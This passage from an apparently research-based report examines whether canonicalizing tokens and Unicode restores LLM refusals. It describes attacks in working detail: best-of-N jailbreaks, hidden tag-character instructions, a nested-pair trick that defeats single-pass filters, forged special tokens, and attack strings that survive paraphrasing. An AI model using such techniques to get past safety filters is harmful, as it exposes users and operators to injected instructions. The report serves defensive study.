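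This remedy takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned on only 10,000 short questions, whereas here a language model has to write billions of tokens before training can begin. Applying StochasTok after pretraining falls somewhere in between. Sims and colleagues trained a small model for 30,000 steps with normal tokens, then for 2,000 more with random splits. Those extra steps, about 7% more training, brought the model close to perfect accuracy on spelling questions.

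It is also uncertain whether adding safety data during pretraining would make refusal less dependent on tokens. Refusals written by a language model normally use standard spelling and canonical tokens, like those in later safety training, so a model might learn to refuse more firmly and still fail when the tokens are unusual. Developers could test this by pretraining two models with the same added refusals, using canonical tokens for one and random splits for the other, and comparing how they respond to harmful and harmless requests under new splits.

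Another option is to remove dangerous material from pretraining. A model that never learned how to do something harmful can't explain it well, however the request is tokenized. This works only if the filter removes the right knowledge, and current filters may target other content. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data from pretraining, and leaves detection of individual harms to future versions. Beam learned its safety principles later, from a separate safety-trained copy of the model, so its refusals could still depend on the form of the examples used in that training.

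## Can inputs be cleaned before the model reads them?

A service can convert input to a standard form before the model reads it, instead of retraining the model. Researchers call this canonicalization. Canonicalizing tokens undoes an unusual split without changing the text. It works completely wherever a service can apply it, but most users of hosted models can't send unusual tokens anyway. Canonicalizing characters changes the text itself to reverse alterations that anyone can type, but it misses many of them and damages some legitimate text.

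### Re-encoding tokens

To canonicalize tokens, a service decodes them to text and encodes the text again. If a caller sends a sequence v that spells the string x, then

τ(κ(v)) = τ(x)

where κ is the decoding function and τ the encoding function. The right-hand side is the canonical tokenization by definition, and it depends only on the string. With the toy tokenizer, lo, w, er· and l, o, w, e, r, · both decode to "lower", which encodes to low, er·.

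This gives the whole system the tokenization invariance that *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* describes as an ideal for models. The model may still be sensitive to unusual splits, but it never receives any from the caller. The method works equally well in every language.

Re-encoding also removes splits that someone chose for a good reason. It would bring back the glitch tokens that GlitchPatch replaces and undo the digit grouping that improved Llama's arithmetic. A service would have to apply GlitchPatch or digit grouping after re-encoding.

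### Duplicate tokens

Geh and colleagues argue that re-encoding, which they call the obvious defence, solves the problem completely only if the tokenizer is one-to-one, and most are not. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both spell "q". The researchers count 8,381 pairs of tokens with the same spelling in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

These duplicates don't seem to weaken the protection. Whichever token for "q" a caller sends, the service decodes it to the same letter, and the tokenizer then encodes that letter in its usual way. The method only requires the tokenizer to always give the same output for the same string. The service does lose the information about which token the caller sent. This could matter to a researcher studying a rare token, but few other people would notice.

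Counting pairs also makes duplication look more common than it is, because 100 tokens with the same spelling form 4,950 pairs. Most of Gemma 2's pairs are probably tokens for single bytes. Half of the 256 possible bytes are not characters by themselves, and decoders usually show all of them as the same replacement symbol. Those 128 byte tokens and the token for the symbol itself look alike, which gives 129 × 128 / 2 = 8,256 pairs. If another 125 byte tokens each duplicate an ordinary character such as "q", the total is exactly the reported 8,381. Geh and colleagues do not give this breakdown, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

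A service can still corrupt a user's text if it decodes byte tokens one at a time. An emoji spelled with four byte tokens would become four replacement symbols. The emoji decodes correctly if the service joins the bytes first.

### Text that spells a special token

Text that spells a special token is a more serious problem. Suppose a caller asks about `[END]`, the end-of-turn marker in the earlier example, and sends it in ordinary tokens. A standard tokenizer would re-encode the text as the special token, turning a harmless question into one that contains a forged role marker. Nameless tokenization would prevent this.

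Cleaning characters can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 variations of markers by changing case, adding spaces and invisible characters, substituting wide letters and applying Unicode normalization. With standard encoding, 27.3% of the variations produced a special token. With the setting that treats special tokens as ordinary text, 5.1% still did. Filters that search for the spelling of each marker blocked all the variations in this test. But a filter that runs before the cleaning step could miss an altered marker that the cleaning then restores.

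### Where re-encoding can't help

People who run an open model themselves can skip the re-encoding step. Services that accept tokens could switch to accepting only text, but Geh and colleagues point out that some customers need to send tokens for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. Re-encoding on the server would be less restrictive, though these customers would lose control over how their text is split into tokens.

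A model's own output is harder to clean, because the model reads each token as soon as it writes it. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that with Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers, once an output becomes non-canonical, it stays non-canonical no matter which tokens follow.

A Unigram tokenizer gives each token a probability and chooses the split with the highest product. If a model writes a word in a non-canonical split, adding more tokens can't make that split canonical, because they multiply its product and the canonical split's product by the same amount. For example, if the products are 0.02 and 0.05 and the next token has a probability of 0.1, they become 0.002 and 0.005, so the tokenizer still wouldn't choose the model's split.

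If a chat service stores conversations as text, it re-encodes each finished reply when the user sends the next message, so non-canonical tokens would affect only the reply in which they occur. Re-encoding a reply while the model is writing it would take more computation, because the model would have to reprocess everything from the first changed token.

Re-encoding can also make a record misleading. If a model writes 521 as three separate digit tokens, it computes them in three steps, but the re-encoded text may contain 521 as one token. A monitor that examines the model's activations on the re-encoded text would then be studying a computation the model didn't perform when it wrote the number.

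### Unicode normalization

Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, often has several ways to write the same thing. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections, describes two types of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences should always look and behave alike. For example, "é" can be written as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalents have the same abstract meaning but look or behave differently, as with "a" and a circled "a". Unicode has four normalization forms that convert text to a standard version.

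| Form | é | Circled a |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | one character | unchanged |
| NFD | e plus an accent | unchanged |
| NFKC | one character | a |
| NFKD | e plus an accent | a |

NFKC, a Unicode normalization, can convert circled letters and the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting to ordinary ones, much as XGLM's tokenizer does in *TokSuite*. But it also removes differences that matter, for example by turning 2⁵, which is 32, into 25.

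### Lookalike letters

None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. Converting the Cyrillic letter to the Latin one requires a table of lookalikes.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared two such tables for cleaning the input to detectors of AI-written text. One was a hand-picked list of 47 pairs, and the other was Unicode's full list.

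| Result | 47 pairs | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors with more false accusations on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

With the short list, detection recovered to 86–104% of its level on unaltered text. The full list removed more substitutions but did not restore detection. It maps different ordinary characters to the same letter. This may be harmless when comparing two web addresses, but it corrupts text that a model has to read.

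Even a short list of look-alike letters to replace can damage text in other languages. The Russian word "мама" contains two Cyrillic letters that look like the Latin "a". Replacing them would mix alphabets in a way the model has rarely seen, which is the problem the cleaning is meant to solve. A service could reduce the damage by replacing letters only in words that already mix alphabets.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on detecting AI-written text, cleans text more aggressively. It replaces lookalike characters, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. Removing accents turns "José" into "Jose". In Vietnamese, it can change a word's meaning, since "má" can mean "mother" and "ma" means "ghost".

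The paper also found that cleaning inputs helps when the detector is in use but not when it is being trained, because cleaning the training data removes the altered examples the detector learns from. The same presumably applies to safety training on altered requests.

### Invisible characters

Invisible characters are easier to remove because they usually add nothing to the text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* inserted zero-width characters into documents, and cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly. One detector wrongly labelled 98.5% of the altered human texts as AI-written before cleaning and 1.0% after.

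Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, however. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of hidden instructions, warns that removing every zero-width character can break text in Indic scripts and emoji made by joining several others. It recommends removing suspicious zero-width sequences and all tag characters, invisible characters that can spell out English sentences. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* notes that the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales depend on tag characters. Without them, all three become a plain black flag.

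Amazon Web Services (AWS) also describes a mistake in a commonly suggested filter, which deletes tag characters in a single pass. Java stores each tag character as two halves, so an attacker can place one complete pair between the halves of another. Deleting the inner pair then joins the outer halves into a new tag character, just as deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". The filter therefore has to repeat until nothing changes.

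Most tests of invisible characters concern prompt injection, not refusal. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, five models almost never followed hidden instructions unless they had tools or hints for decoding them. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages, cleaning the pages' code and Unicode made models follow the instructions less often. According to the paper, cleaning may also make the system retrieve fewer relevant passages.

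### Spelling correction

Normalization can't repair "lowwer", because every character in it is ordinary. A spelling corrector could, but no published study appears to have tested one on misspelt harmful requests. The nearest test is in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which included a baseline defence that deleted words not in a dictionary. Against the PAIR jailbreak, this defence was much less effective than SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of a prompt and combines the results. This is unsurprising because PAIR rewords requests in ordinary English. Deleting a misspelt word also removes part of the request, whereas correcting it would restore a word the model may have learned to refuse.

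In Aswal and Jaiswal's tests, ChatGPT-4o-mini gave harmful responses to about a quarter of correctly spelt requests that mixed Hindi and English. This suggests that even a perfect spelling corrector would leave the rate at roughly a quarter if the languages stayed mixed. A real corrector might also change names, slang, code and Hindi words it did not recognise.

Rewriting the whole message is a stronger form of correction. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase harmful requests that ended in a computer-generated attack string. This lowered Vicuna's attack success rate from 79% to 5% and Guanaco's from 96% to 33%, close to their rates without the string. ChatGPT usually dropped the string because it made no sense. But paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered the quality of Vicuna's answers by about 10% and Guanaco's by about 15%. The researchers also showed, using Llama 2, that an attacker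 who knows the paraphrasing model can design a string that it will copy into its paraphrase.

### A harmless message, step by step

Suppose a caller sends the question "How do I bake a lemon cake for Thea?", followed by an England flag emoji. The "o" in "How" is Cyrillic, "bake" is in full-width letters, "lemon" contains an invisible character, and "cake" is misspelt and follows two spaces. The caller has also split the text into unusual tokens.

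| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| Decode the tokens | The unusual split disappears |
| Apply NFKC | ｂａｋｅ → bake |
| Remove invisible characters | "lemon" is clean, but the England flag becomes a black flag |
| Replace lookalikes | Cyrillic "о" → Latin "o" |
| Collapse spaces | Two spaces → one |
| Correct spelling | caek → cake, but perhaps also Thea → Tea |
| Encode the text | The model receives canonical tokens |

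The model can now read the question easily, but it may suggest a cake to serve with tea. Collapsing the spaces would have broken any Python code in the message, because Python uses indentation to group commands.

None of these cleaning steps would undo a gentler rewording, a mixture of languages or an emoji that replaces a word. Cleaning the user's message also wouldn't remove an extra space at the end of the chat template, because the server adds the template separately.

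### Does cleaning restore refusal?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They used best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if any version gets a harmful answer. They tested 100 versions of each of 100 harmful requests. The alterations scrambled words, changed capitalization and replaced some characters. The cleaning step applied NFKC, deleted invisible characters, converted capitals to lower case and collapsed spaces.

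For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 89 of the 100 requests both with and without cleaning. The 100 versions of each request stayed distinct after cleaning because it did not unscramble words or restore replaced characters. The share of individual attempts that succeeded rose from 11.3% to 15.0% with cleaning. Converting random capitals to lower case may have made the requests easier to understand without making the model refuse.

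Perfect cleaning would not have stopped the attack either. When the researchers sent each request in its plain form 100 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 52 of the 100 requests. Cleaning can at best restore the refusals a model gives to plain text.

Adding a safety classifier after the cleaning step lowered the number of successful requests from 89 to 78 with WildGuard and to 23 with Llama Guard 3. In a separate run without cleaning, Llama Guard 3 lowered the number to 16, so there is no sign that cleaning helped the classifier. The study did not measure how often these defences affected harmless requests.

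This is only one set of alterations, and the cleaning step was poorly suited to it. A filter for invisible or lookalike characters might restore refusals of requests altered in those ways, as similar filters restored the performance of AI-text detectors. No published study appears to have measured this.

### Random retokenization

Jain and colleagues tested the opposite of canonicalization against computer-generated attack strings, using BPE-dropout to split every prompt at random. The table shows how well this worked as a filter when BPE-dropout skipped 40% of merges. AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to harmless instructions.

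| Model | Success of the attack string | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% → 52% | 54.4 → 47.6 |
| Guanaco | 95% → 52% | 53.2 → 48.9 |
| Falcon | 70% → 78% | not reported |

The filter only partly protected two of the models. It also made their ordinary answers worse and slightly increased how often they answered harmful requests without an attack string.

Retokenization looks better in a later study, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025). It lowered the average attack success rate across plain harmful requests and five jailbreaks from 43.3% to 18.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 59.4% to 39.0% for Qwen1.5 1.8B. But it raised the success rate of the AutoDAN jailbreak on the same Llama model from 10.0% to 15.7%, and that of plain harmful requests on another small Qwen model from 14.3% to 18.6%. Small models may also have failed to understand some retokenized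 requests, so fewer harmful answers may not mean more refusals.

Random splitting makes little sense as a defence against unusual tokens because it produces them. It might work better with a model trained on random splits, which is why Jain and colleagues suggested using BPE-dropout in fine-tuning.

### What providers document

In *Prompt injection security*, AWS tells users of Bedrock, its service for running models, to validate and sanitize input themselves before it reaches the service or the tokenizer. Bedrock's optional guardrails can block messages that contain tag characters, but do not clean the text and pass it on.

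In 2025 the security company FireTail tested whether chatbots would read hidden instructions in invisible characters. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reported that Google declined to change Gemini because it considered the attack social engineering, meaning that it depends on deceiving the user. FireTail's results don't show whether the resistant products removed the characters or their models ignored them.

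Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes a small classifier for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection. Meta changed the classifier's tokenization method to resist altered spacing and fragmented tokens. This change protects only the classifier, because the chat model behind it still uses its own tokenizer and may receive the original message.

If only the classifier receives the cleaned message, it may approve the message while the chat model reads hidden text in the original. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends testing that safety tools and the main model handle Unicode in the same way. It also advises services to compare the original message with the cleaned version and log what the cleaning removed, so that a hidden character can serve as a warning.
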